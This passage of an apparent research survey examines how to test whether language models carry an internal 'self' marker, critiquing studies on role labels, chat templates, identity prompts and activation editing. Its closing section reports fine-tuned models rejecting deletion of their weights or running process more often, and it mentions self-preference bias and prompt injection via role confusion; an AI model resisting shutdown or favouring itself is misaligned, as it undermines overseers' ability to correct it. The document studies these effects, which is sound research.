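A second limit is that the model may not have treated "Me" as itself. The game invited the players to describe a hypothetical character or themselves, and the assistant's lines came from a prepared pool. Waking at dawn is an odd thing for a language model to say about itself. According to G., models' ability to recognise their own outputs is tied to the assistant persona, so the model may treat a description that doesn't fit that persona as a character's.

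Bogdan and Lindsey also compare patterns of accuracy and routing without giving a confidence interval for the difference, so a small effect remains possible.

Their conversations already contain most of what a direct test for a mark would need. A researcher could train a new probe to separate self-descriptions from descriptions of third parties, and compare its scores for the two speakers:

(assistant on itself − assistant on others) − (user on themselves − user on others)

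If the four average scores were 3.0, 1.0, 2.6 and 1.0, the result would be (3.0 − 1.0) − (2.6 − 1.0) = 0.4. The user's self-descriptions also begin with "Me" and use "I", so the subtraction removes the pronoun's usual effect and anything that marks a speaker talking about themselves. The order of the descriptions would have to vary, because the assistant's self-description always came second and the user's always third.

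### The same scene inside a book

Changing who a description applies to often changes the setting too, which can weaken a probe's response to everything. Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote their scenarios of harm to the model and of a user's suffering as lines of dialogue between two characters in a book the user was writing. Most of the wording stayed the same, but the model was no longer the target of the harm. On the pain direction, the gap between harm and suffering fell to 22% of its previous size in the median model.

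That looks like good evidence that the direction depends on who is harmed, but the book also shrank differences between the scenarios generally. The spread of scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58 of its original size on the pain, fear, negative-emotion and sadness directions, and on a random one. Shrinkage of about 0.54 would have left the gap more than twice as large as the 0.22 that remained, so something else probably reduced it too. That effect may not be specific to pain, since the gap on the random direction fell even further, to 0.14 of its original size. Tagliabue and colleagues caution, though, that this gap was small to begin with and its ratio is less stable.

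Here the frame multiplies the differences between scores, so the researcher has to divide by the change in spread rather than subtract the score of a neutral line placed in the same book. Estimating that change requires a wide range of scenarios in both settings.

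## The same message under a different role label

A stricter control keeps the text the same and changes only the label for who sent it. Studies of whether a model recognises its own writing can't use this control, because they compare texts by different authors, who write differently.

### How a text gives its author away

Ackerman and Panickssery built their authorship direction for Llama3-8b-Instruct from news summaries and other short texts, half written by the model and half by people. They asked the model who wrote each text, with answers such as "Me" and "Someone else", and kept 290 pairs in which it judged both texts correctly. The direction is the difference between the means for the model's texts and the human ones.

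Steering with this direction made the model claim or deny writing almost any text, and deleting it cut the rate of claims from about 50% to under 30%, so the model does use it. It is less clear what the direction represents. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other end were rude or technical. A direction for "sounds like a chat assistant" would give the same result, and would also respond to other assistants' writing. Indeed, once Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones but mostly not from those of other AI models.

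They also tried to remove a pronoun confound. They had the model output one word from pairs such as "I" or "He" and "Yes" or "No", and subtracted the resulting direction from the authorship direction. Some pronoun information remained in the authorship direction after the subtraction. The model answered "Me" when asked whether the abbreviation for Maine is "Me" or "Mn", but it switched to "Mn" when they steered it strongly away from self-authorship.

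Predictability is another cue. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own and four other models' answers to 20 prompts. They measured the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is low when the model is confident about what comes next. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in an assistant message, a user message or plain text. Each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so Llama's writing isn't simply easier to predict.

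A model predicts its own text well, and G. and Lindsey found that a run of predictable tokens lowers the entropy of later predictions even in a base model. A probe that separates a model's text from other people's could therefore be detecting predictability. But predictability doesn't fully explain models' answers about authorship. G. found that the same Llama model answers that it did not write famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it has memorised and predicts very well. In Ackerman and Panickssery's data, predictability had a correlation of at most 0.16 with the model's judgements. A probe can still use a cue that has little effect on the model's answers.

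### One text in three messages

Li and colleagues removed style differences by giving the same text three different role labels. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions, such as one of a ledger page with three entries. Each was 49 to 65 tokens long and contained no first- or second-person wording, role names or instructions. They placed each description in an assistant message, a user message and a system message in turn, and kept everything after that message identical. In the main version, the message opened the conversation. In a second version, called natural order, it followed a user's request to "write a short description".

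Since the model wrote none of these texts, the study concerns its role and not authorship.

Let D_AU be the distance between a text's activations in the assistant and user versions, and define D_AS and D_US in the same way for the other two pairs. The distance ratio for the assistant role is

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

Suppose D_US = 2, D_AU = 7 and D_AS = 9. Then R_A = 2/8 = 0.25, so the user and system versions are much closer to each other than either is to the assistant version. The corresponding ratios for the user and system roles are 9/4.5 = 2.0 and 7/5.5 = 1.27.

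Under the study's 80% rule, a layer carries the mark if the assistant ratio is lowest for at least 60 of the 75 test texts. Li and colleagues checked this both on the message itself and at the last token of the prompt, and passing either check was enough. A model carries the mark if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network does.

R_A is the smallest ratio exactly when the user and system versions are the closest pair. The 80% rule therefore measures how consistently the assistant version stands apart, not how far. Distances of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 would pass just as 2, 7 and 9 do, provided the order held across texts. Some pair has to be the closest, so a small but consistent effect of the template could be enough to pass. Other measures are needed to show that the difference is large.

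The texts cover 15 subjects, with two wordings for each. Li and colleagues fitted directions on one wording and tested them on the other, so no direction could succeed by matching phrases from the fitting texts. Each wording came in five versions that differ only in their numbers, so the 75 test texts are closer to 15 independent examples. For most of their confidence intervals, they therefore resampled whole wordings rather than single texts.

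### Carrying the mark and using it

Thirteen of the 25 models had the mark. To find out which could use it, Li and colleagues asked, "Who wrote the message before this question?" The options were "You (the AI assistant)", "The user" and "The system", in varying order. A model counted as recognising its own messages if it chose "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages.

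Seven models passed, and all seven were among the 13 with the mark. If recognition had nothing to do with the mark, the chance of this would be

13/25 × 12/24 × 11/23 × 10/22 × 9/21 × 8/20 × 7/19 = C(13,7) / C(25,7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

The probability of 0.004 is correct only if the seven models are independent, but they include two closely related pairs, gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-27B with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Counting each pair as one model raises the probability to about 0.014. If the threshold is lowered from 80% to 70%, three more models qualify and the probability is 0.024. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the evidence is weaker than it would be at 0.004.

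The models counted as recognising their own messages also do so to very different degrees. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b claimed 97% of its assistant messages as its own and none of the other messages. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B claimed 17% of its assistant messages and 5% of system messages. Moonlight-16B, which lacks the mark, said "you" with probability 0.66 for assistant messages and 0.59 for the next highest kind of message. A cut-off of 7 points would have made it an exception to the pattern.

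A model that doesn't answer "you" may not be failing, since somebody else wrote the text. A conversation that opens with an assistant message is also odd. In natural order, Gemma-4-31B recognised its messages and carried the mark at the last token of the prompt, though it did neither in the main version. Five of the 17 models in that version recognised their messages, and again all five carried the mark.

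### How the mark compares with an ordinary word

Any change early in a prompt alters later activations somewhat. To measure this, Li and colleagues put the same text in a user message twice and changed one word in the sentence that introduced it, such as "the hospital's record" to "the school's record". They used 32 such word pairs.

They then compared the model's next-token predictions across the text. In the models that recognised their messages, changing an ordinary word had a median effect 8% as large as changing the label from user to assistant. In the models with neither the mark nor recognition, the median effect was 81% as large.

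They also compared the assistant message with the difference between user and system messages, to see whether all roles differ from one another or only the model's own role differs from the rest. User and system messages differed more than two ordinary words did, by median factors of 1.2 to 2.9, but this margin was no larger in models with the mark. By contrast, the assistant message's effect on predictions rose from 0.46 times the user-system difference in models with neither property to 1.3 times in those with only the mark and 5.1 times in those that also recognised their messages.

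These prediction results overlap with the distance ratio. For a small difference δ between two last-layer activations, the divergence between the resulting predictions is approximately

½ δᵀFδ

where F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Doubling δ quadruples the divergence, so an R_A of 0.25 should give a ratio of about 1/0.25² = 16. The models followed this pattern closely (a rank correlation of 0.94), but that is partly built in, because a model calculates its predictions from its last-layer activations. The prediction results show how large the mark is but are not independent evidence about what it means.

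How long the difference lasts is more informative. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between an assistant message and the same text in another role was 99% as large in the last third of the message as in the first. The difference between a user and a system message was 50% as large, and the effect of an ordinary earlier word was 39% as large. This model continues to distinguish the assistant's text until the end of the message.

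### Editing the mark

Li and colleagues next changed the mark directly. At each layer they found the eight directions along which assistant and user versions of the fitting texts differed most. For an activation x and the matching activation y from the other version, the edit is

x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

where the columns of B are the eight directions. If x has a value of 5 along one of them and y has a value of 1, the edit changes the 5 to a 1 and leaves everything perpendicular to the eight directions alone. Removal gives an assistant message the user version's values, and installation does the reverse. The edit covered the message and what followed it, up to the start of the model's reply, but not the role label itself.

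The table shows how much of the gap in "you" answers each edit closed. Above 100%, the edit overshot.

| Model | "You" for assistant / user message | Removal | Installation | Removal along random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.80 / 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 0.97 / 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
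| MiMo-V2.6 9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Replacing all the activations would necessarily change the answer, because it would turn the assistant version into the user version. Replacing only eight directions per layer, out of thousands, was enough to change it, while replacing eight random ones usually did very little. The contrast is weaker in MiMo and EXAONE, where random directions closed 36% and 21% of a gap that was already small. In GLM-5.3-Flash, removal eliminated the claims but installation created hardly any, so those directions seem to be necessary for recognition in that model but far from sufficient.

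### A game that never asks who wrote a message

Li and colleagues designed a number-guessing game to test whether the edited directions matter only for questions about authorship. In the game, the setter picks a secret number and the guesser tries to find it. One message reads, "I'm the setter for this game." If that message has the assistant label, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead", but if it has the user label, the model should guess a number.

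The announcement contains "I", unlike the 150 descriptions. Its wording is the same under both labels, so the model can't determine the right move from the pronoun alone and has to identify who "I" refers to.

Li and colleagues decided in advance to run the edits only where the unedited model played correctly. This excluded MiMo and EXAONE, which acted as the setter almost regardless of the label. The edits covered the four remaining models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and two versions of the game's rules. Of 18 edits, 13 moved the model's role in the predicted direction, five had no effect, and none moved it the other way. Edits along random directions changed the role in at most 2% of games.

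Removing the mark took gpt-oss-120b from always acting as the setter to never doing so. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removal changed nothing in 200 games, although the same kind of edit had eliminated its "you" answers. That model must have another way to tell whose announcement it was. It might use the role label directly, since the edit left the label untouched, or hold a second copy of the information outside the edited directions. So the mark affects more than one task, but models don't always depend on it.

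### Seven other explanations

Li and colleagues list seven other ways to read their results and give an answer to each.

| Alternative explanation | Li and colleagues' answer |
|---|---|
| The surface of the template sets the message apart | phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B carry the mark although their templates add no formatting to assistant messages; installing the mark in a user message, which has no such formatting, creates a claim |
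| Any two roles differ this much | User and system messages don't stand apart from each other in the same way |
| Training on assistant turns produces the difference in every chat model | Twelve chat models don't carry the mark |
| Models don't use the edited directions | Removal and installation change the answers about authorship |
| The directions serve only that one question | They also change the role a model takes in the game |
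| The edit stops the model reading the message properly | Models still report the last number in the message correctly at least 93% of the time |
| The edit damages computation in general | Models still multiply two numbers correctly at least 93% of the time |

The answers about the edits are convincing, apart from the gaps in the game, but the answer about training on assistant turns is less convincing. Twelve models had this training and still lack the mark, so the training isn't enough to produce it. That doesn't establish what the mark represents in the other 13 models, because some training could just teach a model to represent the assistant format more strongly.

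The answer about the template's surface formatting is the weakest. Installation copies values into the user message from an assistant message that had the extra formatting. If those values encode "this text followed the formatting", the user message will then carry that information too. The result shows that the model can produce a claim when the message lacks the formatting, but it doesn't show that the directions represent something other than the formatting.

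### Formatting inside assistant messages

Many templates put more than a role name around an assistant message. In Qwen3.8-27B, earlier assistant messages begin with an empty pair of reasoning tags, which user and system messages don't have. The template has an option to leave the tags out, and Li and colleagues used that option as a control.

With reasoning switched off, removing the empty block lowered the probability of "you" for assistant messages from 0.79 to 0.10. The assistant version stood apart at only nine of the 64 layers on the message text and at no layer at the end of the prompt. All nine layers are in the first fifth of the network, so under the study's rule the model no longer carries the mark. For this model in this mode, the label "assistant" has very little effect without the empty block.

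The control supplies three cells of a crossed design.

| Label | With the empty block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| User | Missing | 0.04 |

The missing condition is a user message that begins with an empty reasoning block. If the model produced "you" at a rate of about 0.79 there too, the block alone would explain the result. A rate near 0.04 would mean that the result depends on both the label and the block, which would be harder to explain as a response to a pair of tags.

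Formatting mattered less elsewhere. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.8-27B kept the mark on the message text at 51 layers when the block was removed, and it still claimed 63% of its messages as its own, down from about 96%. The extra formatting clearly isn't the main cause in gpt-oss, whose template adds two tokens to assistant messages. When Li and colleagues prevented all later tokens from attending to those two, claims fell from 77% to 61% in the smaller model and from 97% to 94% in the larger one. Removing the mark as well eliminated the remaining claims.

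The added tokens also push the message further from the start of the input. This could matter because *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to keep roles apart can rely on how close text is to the start rather than on its role. When Li and colleagues gave the later tokens the same position numbers in both versions, the probability of "you" in Qwen3.8-27B changed only from 0.795 to 0.791, so position doesn't explain that model's answers.

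In the main comparison, all seven models that recognise their messages have templates that add something before the assistant's text. The two marked models with no added formatting, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, don't recognise theirs. The sample therefore can't show whether recognition depends on the mark, the formatting, or both.

There are exceptions in each direction. ERNIE-4.5 has tags around its assistant messages but neither carries the mark nor recognises the messages, so formatting isn't sufficient for recognition. Gemma-4-31B has no added formatting but still recognised its messages in natural order, so formatting isn't necessary. More models like Gemma would be very useful. The best evidence would come from applying the block control and the attention control to every model that recognises its messages, since Li and colleagues describe these controls only for Qwen3.8-27B and the two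 gpt-oss models.

### A self or a format label?

No model wrote the texts, yet 13 models marked them when they appeared under the assistant label. The mark therefore depends on the template, not the text's real origin, which supports interpreting it as a format label. Qwen3.8-27B's dependence on an empty pair of tags also supports this interpretation.

Two studies of error correction show how much the role label alone can change a model's behaviour. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's unfinished reply. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is in the user's message and 28% when it is in the model's reply, its "blind spot" is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5%.

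Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a direction, then subtracted it from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In most tests the models then corrected more of their own mistakes, while a random direction generally had little effect. At the highest strength, Llama occasionally wrote a new assistant label before its correction, as though the mistake had come from a user whose turn was over, so the direction seems to represent turns in a conversation. Tsui limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship, because changing the label also changed whether the model was continuing a message or starting a new one.

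Chen, Su and colleagues (*The Self-Correction Illusion*, 2026) go further and call the self that fails to correct itself a "chat-template artifact". They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In the comparison versions, they also repeated the step word for word as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. This raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the step by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

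Part of that increase has nothing to do with roles. Chen and colleagues tested a series of wrappers on 30 maths problems with Qwen2.5-72B.

| How the false step appears | Explicit corrections |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's reasoning | 16.7% |
| Repeated in square brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated after "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| Repeated between plain tags | 40.0% |
| Repeated in a system message, between "memory" tags | 70.0% |

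Setting the step apart with plain tags accounts for 23.3 of the 53.3 points. The last row adds 30 more, but it changes the word in the tags as well as the role. In a system message, a nonsense word in the tags worked less well than "memory", so the 30 points don't measure the effect of the role alone. Repeating the step inside the model's reasoning added only 6.7 points, which rules out repetition as the main cause.

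These results show that the label controls behaviour, but they don't show whether the model uses the assistant label to identify its own messages or responds to it only as a format label. In either case, changing the label should change how the model treats a mistake.

The case for self-representation is that several models can use the mark to answer a question about authorship and to choose the right move in a game that never mentions authorship. Swapping the corresponding values between user and system messages barely affects how often the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models answer "you", so the answers depend on something specific to the assistant's side. The chat template is also the only record a deployed model has of who said what. An empty reasoning block could be a sensible cue if the model's real replies in that mode normally follow one, since a message without it would look like something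 the model hadn't written.

On this view, a functional self can rely on a format label. Li and colleagues define a functional self as the ability to tell what belongs to one's own role from what comes from elsewhere. A model meets that definition if its later computation uses a format label to identify text as its own. People also use cues to tell what they wrote, such as their handwriting or the name on an email account.

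This definition is modest, though, because a program that sorts a chat log by sender also meets it. The mark would be more than a label if it responded to evidence that the label is wrong, but existing findings on this are mixed. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representation of a role also responds to writing style, which can outweigh the label. A mark measured on neutral descriptions may therefore behave quite differently on text that sounds like a user or an assistant.

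G. and Lindsey's results on OLMo-3 32B suggest that a model's response to its own text can stop depending on the role label during training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text only in assistant messages. After further training on preferences between answers, it also showed this difference in user messages and plain text. The difference could still come from predictability.

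A direct test would keep the assistant label and formatting but tell the model that a different system wrote the earlier assistant messages. Suppose the model then stops answering "you" when asked who wrote them. If the mark stays the same size, it reflects the format, and the model is using other information to judge authorship. If the mark shrinks too, it tracks authorship. The reverse test would put the model's own earlier reply in a user message that identifies the reply as the model's. Both tests change the wording about authorship between conditions, so each needs a control in which the same sentence refers to a different message.

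Until somebody runs such a test, the mark is best described as a representation of the assistant's turn. There is good evidence that gpt-oss treats that turn as its own. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, much of the same evidence disappears when an empty pair of tags is removed.

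## Prompts that assign, withhold or deny an identity

A role label marks a message as the assistant's without describing the assistant. A researcher who needs a reference point for "self" can add a description, such as "You are an AI assistant", and measure how close other activations are to the ones it produces. A prompt used this way is an anchor prompt, though the term has no settled use. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), for example, the anchor is a date in the prompt that changes which facts the model recalls.

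Using "You are an AI assistant" as an anchor is circular, because the prompt supplies the identity it is meant to detect. If a model is told "You are a lighthouse keeper", its activations will contain information about lighthouse keepers, but this doesn't show that the model already represented itself as one. Comparing the anchor with a question like "What are you?" doesn't solve this, since the two could be similar because both contain "you".

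A prompt that assigns an identity can also introduce traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) builds directions for traits such as evil, and its neutral prompts begin "You are a helpful assistant" before asking for kindness or ethical answers. That is reasonable for finding a trait, because the comparison prompts also describe an assistant, so the shared identity cancels out. Using the same neutral prompts as the reference point for "self" would add helpfulness and kindness to it. Anthropic writes that even the people who shape the assistant persona don't fully know who it is.

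### What each variant presupposes

| Variant | Sample wording | What it still presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| True name | You are Llama, a large language model trained by Meta. | Everything: the name, the maker and the kind of thing |
| False name | You are Qwen, a large language model trained by Alibaba. (given to Llama) | That the addressee is a language model |
| Denied name | You are not Llama. | That Llama is a relevant possibility |
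| Question | Who are you? | An addressee, and one that counts as a "who" |
| No addressee | What is happening as this text is processed? | That something is processing text |
| Open prompt | There is no user request. Generate. | That users normally make requests and something generates answers |
| No chat template | Who are you? (as plain text) | The same as the question, but without an assistant label |

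Leaving identity out of a prompt may not withhold it, because a trained model can supply its own. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude 3 Sonnet's default answer to "Who are you?" begins "I am a large language model". A probe that averages activations over the reply would pick up those words. Reading the activation at the last token before the reply avoids them, although that activation already reflects the model's prediction of how the reply will start.

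Tagliabue and colleagues tested how much an assigned identity matters to their pain direction. They removed the chat template, labelled the two parties "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and had Speaker 1 open with "Who are you?" Speaker 2 answered with one of nine identities. They then measured how much higher harm to Speaker 2 scored than Speaker 1's own suffering. The gap was 1.29 when Speaker 2 gave the model's real name, 1.27 for a talking teapot, 1.16 for a nurse called Maria, and 1.07 with no identity. Without the other conditions, the real-name result could look like self-representation.

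The pain direction therefore depends very little on the identity in the prompt. This is less clear evidence about the model's own identity, because the models may not have adopted the characters. Some base models kept repeating "I am Maria". A false identity is a useful control only if the researcher checks that the model has adopted it.

### Switching the chat template off

In a September 2026 study, Maczan measured how much the template contributes to what models write about themselves. The study used eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. The base models received the prompts as plain text, and the tuned models received them with and without the template. A judge model scored 9,600 answers. The first three rows below cover prompts that invite self-reference, and the self-reference scores run from 0 to 2.

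| Measure | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Answers asserting experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Self-reference, open prompts | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Self-reference, factual questions | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Tuning raised the rate of disclaimers by 24 percentage points, and the template raised it by another 17. Tuning also raised the rate of claims of experience by 9.5 points, but the template lowered it by 14. The study didn't test a base model with the template, so it can't show whether the template would have any effect without tuning.

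The open prompts matter most for choosing an anchor. The tuned models hardly mentioned themselves when these prompts were in plain text, but their score was seven times as high with the template. An open prompt inside a template is therefore not an identity-free reference, even though its wording does not name anyone.

Some templates contain an explicit identity. Qwen 2.5's default template adds a system message beginning "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" if the researcher doesn't supply one. If Maczan used that default, switching the template off also removed a name from the prompt for three of the eight models. Gemma 2's template adds no such message, yet using it raised the 9B model's disclaimers from 52% to 75%, so an inserted name can't explain the whole effect.

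Maczan then looked for a direction in the activations of three models that corresponded to the disclaimers. This direction was the average middle-layer activation where a model was disclaiming minus the average where it wasn't. Maczan doubled the direction's length and added it to or subtracted it from the activations while the models wrote.

| Disclaimer rate | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
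|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 28% | 33% | 52% |
| Plain text, direction added | 50% | 53% | 75% |
| Template | 40% | 52% | 75% |
| Template, direction added | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Template, direction subtracted | 30% | 25% | 65% |

Adding the direction in plain text raised the rate of disclaimers in all three models to at least the rate they had with the template. Maczan infers that the direction is closely related to how the template works. The match is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the result depends on the dose. With the template on, half the dose barely changed the rate of disclaimers, and Maczan chose the full dose because its effect was large. A more direct test would be to subtract the average plain-text activation from the average template activation and compare the result with the disclaimer direction.

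Subtracting the direction lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 10 points, less than the unexplained 25-point drop caused by a random direction. The 10-point drop could therefore be a general effect of disturbing Qwen's activations. The 30-point rise from adding the direction is better evidence, since the random direction lowered the rate. Testing many random directions would show whether the 25-point drop was unusual.

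Disclaimers and claims of experience also had separate directions, with cosines of 0.17 to 0.44 between them. The template lowers one and raises the other, so comparing templated text with plain text mixes at least two changes. It's safer to keep the format fixed within each comparison and then repeat the comparison in the other format.

### True, false and denied names

Giving a model a false name in the prompt shows whether an effect follows the model's real identity or the assigned one. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two model names after each. A model scores 1 if it always pairs its own real name with good words and the rival's with bad ones, and chance is 0.5.

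GPT-4o scored 0.98 against Gemini on its public website, but 0.53 through the API with no system prompt. The website's system prompt names the model, so the researchers varied the system prompt.

| System prompt | GPT-4o, against Gemini | Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT |
|---|---|---|
| True name | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Rival's name | 0.002 | 0.56 |
| Own name denied (three wordings) | 0.42, 0.50, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.87, 0.77 |
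| Rival's name denied (three wordings) | 0.77, 0.38, 0.82 | 0.85, 0.71, 0.87 |

GPT-4o's preference followed the assigned name almost completely, and Gemini's moved in the same direction but didn't reverse. The preference doesn't depend on training data about the name. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as Kingo, a model the researchers had made up, it preferred Kingo nearly every time.

The assigned name also appears just before the task, so a model might favour it only because it was mentioned recently. The denials test this, because if a recent mention were enough, "You are not ChatGPT" should also favour GPT. In four of the six comparisons, a model instead scored lower when the prompt denied its own name than when it denied the rival's, although one of these differences could be chance.

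The two exceptions share a wording that states only that the model is not ChatGPT "or any other model trained by OpenAI" (or the equivalent for Gemini). The other two wordings add that the model is a different major language model. The reversal may therefore depend on assigning some alternative identity, even a vague one. A bare denial seems to work partly as a mention of the name, which makes it a poor anchor.

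The researchers also replaced the names with pronouns, so that models chose between words like "me" and "myself" and words like "they" and "not me". With no system prompt, GPT-4o paired the "me" words with good words almost every time (0.999), and Gemini usually did (0.78). The researchers take this as a preference for "me" that exists before anyone assigns an identity. But the preference could just as well come from English usage, if "me" appears near positive words more often than "not me" does, and the researchers acknowledge that the pattern may come from linguistic associations. A second version used "we" and "them", where "we" need not include the model. A probe direction built from "me" minus "them" may therefore partly measure good versus bad.

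Models differ in how they identify themselves when there is no system prompt. GPT-4o routinely said it was based on Claude 2.0 when asked through the API which version of Claude it was. Four reasoning models gave the right model family in 314 of 320 such trials. Researchers should therefore ask each model what it is, without suggesting an answer, before assuming that it has no identity without a system prompt.

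All of this concerns answers and not activations, but it suggests a crossed design for probes. The researchers repeated the main result with open-weight models, whose activations anyone can read. Llama 3.3 70B's score against Qwen fell from 0.64 to 0.06 when the prompt called it Qwen. So the same name can belong to the model in one prompt and to a rival in the next. Let s(Llama | Qwen) be a probe's score at the word "Llama" when the system prompt has called the model Qwen. The contrast is

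[s(Llama | Llama) − s(Qwen | Llama)] − [s(Llama | Qwen) − s(Qwen | Qwen)]

With scores of 5, 2, 3 and 4, this gives (5 − 2) − (3 − 4) = 4. The calculation cancels anything that always goes with either name, but not the effect of repeating a name, because the assigned name has already appeared in the system prompt. The researcher can measure and subtract that effect using a prompt that mentions the name without assigning it, such as "The user has also installed Llama, a large language model trained by Meta".

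### Asking about experience without "you"

A prompt can also leave out both names and pronouns. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, from October 2025, the main prompt avoids "you" and every word for consciousness. It asks for a feedback loop and tells the model to "Focus on any focus itself". After the model replies, a second message asks, again without a name or pronoun for the model, "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?"

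In one control condition, the models were told to write a history of the Roman Empire, repeatedly building on their own output. In another, they were told to generate ideas about consciousness as a concept, which raises the topic without self-reference. In a third, they received only the final question. The table gives the share of 50 trials in which a model reported an experience.

| Before the final question | Claude 4 Opus | Six other GPT, Claude and Gemini models |
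|---|---|---|
| Self-referential prompt | 100% | 66% to 100% |
| History | 82% | None |
| Consciousness as a topic | 22% | None, apart from 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Nothing | 100% | None |

The researchers conclude that raising the topic is not enough to produce these reports, and the figures support that for six of the seven models. But the topic prompt lacks the instruction to keep building on earlier output, which the other two prompts have, and no condition combines that instruction with consciousness as a topic. The self-referential prompt also leaves the model's own text about focus in the conversation, and the final answer may continue in the same style. Asking for the inner monologue of a meditating monk would produce similar text about somebody else.

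Self-reference had no effect on Claude 4 Opus when compared with the question alone, but it had an effect of 78 points when compared with the topic control. The researchers suggest that mentioning consciousness triggers a trained disclaimer. If so, the topic control also suppresses the reports that the study counts. This suppression would be invisible in the other models, because their rates were already zero with the question alone.

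A probe doesn't have this floor, because two conditions with report rates of 0% can still produce quite different activations. A probe could therefore measure how much the topic contributes in every model. The design suits probing because the same final question follows each prompt, so a probe can read its last token in all four conditions. The question contains neither "you" nor "AI", but this doesn't withhold an identity, since GPT-4o still began a control answer with "As an AI language model".

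### Many roles instead of one anchor

Lu and colleagues used many contrasts rather than relying on one. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. For the default persona, they asked the same questions with four system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with none. The Assistant Axis is the average activation over the default answers minus the average over the roles that a model fully played.

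A single role's vocabulary, such as a pirate's, contributes little to an average over so many roles. Both sides of the comparison use the form "You are …" and the same questions. The default side is less varied, since it contains only one persona and four fifths of its answers come from prompts that assign an identity or refer to one. A version built only from the answers without a system prompt would show how much those four prompts affect the result.

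Lu and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, on the role averages alone. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers. The default persona lay within 3% of the consultants' end, and the direction had a cosine above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer. This agreement isn't circular, because the analysis didn't use the default persona to find the direction.

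The axis measures how much an answer resembles the assistant's, which is the persona sense of "self". It doesn't follow that the axis represents the model itself, since a human consultant is near the same end as the assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards that end and had them continue "My job is to", the answers described therapists and consultants more often. They think the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and becomes associated with AI later.

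In long conversations, asking the model to reflect on its own processing moved its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, while coding and editing tasks kept them there. An introspective anchor such as "What is happening as this text is processed?" may therefore push a model out of the persona the researcher wants to use as the reference.

Other researchers have built similar directions with less work. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses only five contrast roles and gets a cosine of 0.83 with the published axis, partly because those roles were taken from the far end of that axis. *Many Are My Names* uses 40 prompts that could plausibly be addressed to an assistant or to a character such as a talking dog. Each prompt runs once with no system prompt and once with a character assigned. The default runs therefore have no assigned identity,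 but the direction partly reflects the presence of a system prompt, since only the character runs have one. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) instead estimates a direction for the user's role from ordinary dialogues. Most assistant-like traits point modestly away from it.

### Identities that training installs

Training can also give a model an identity. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to. Each version learned one of five answers: its weights, the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each answer contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

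Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve changes that would end one of these five things. The version trained to identify with its weights rejected their deletion 45 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. The increase was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Most other rejection rates fell, so the training didn't simply make the models resist all change. When told of an identical deployment elsewhere, the untrained models almost never called it "me", while the versions trained to identify with weights, goals and preferences did so in 70 to 83% of answers.

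These results come from forced choices in hypothetical scenarios, with one training run per version. They still show that "You are an AI assistant" doesn't specify what "you" refers to, and that what it refers to can greatly change a model's choices.

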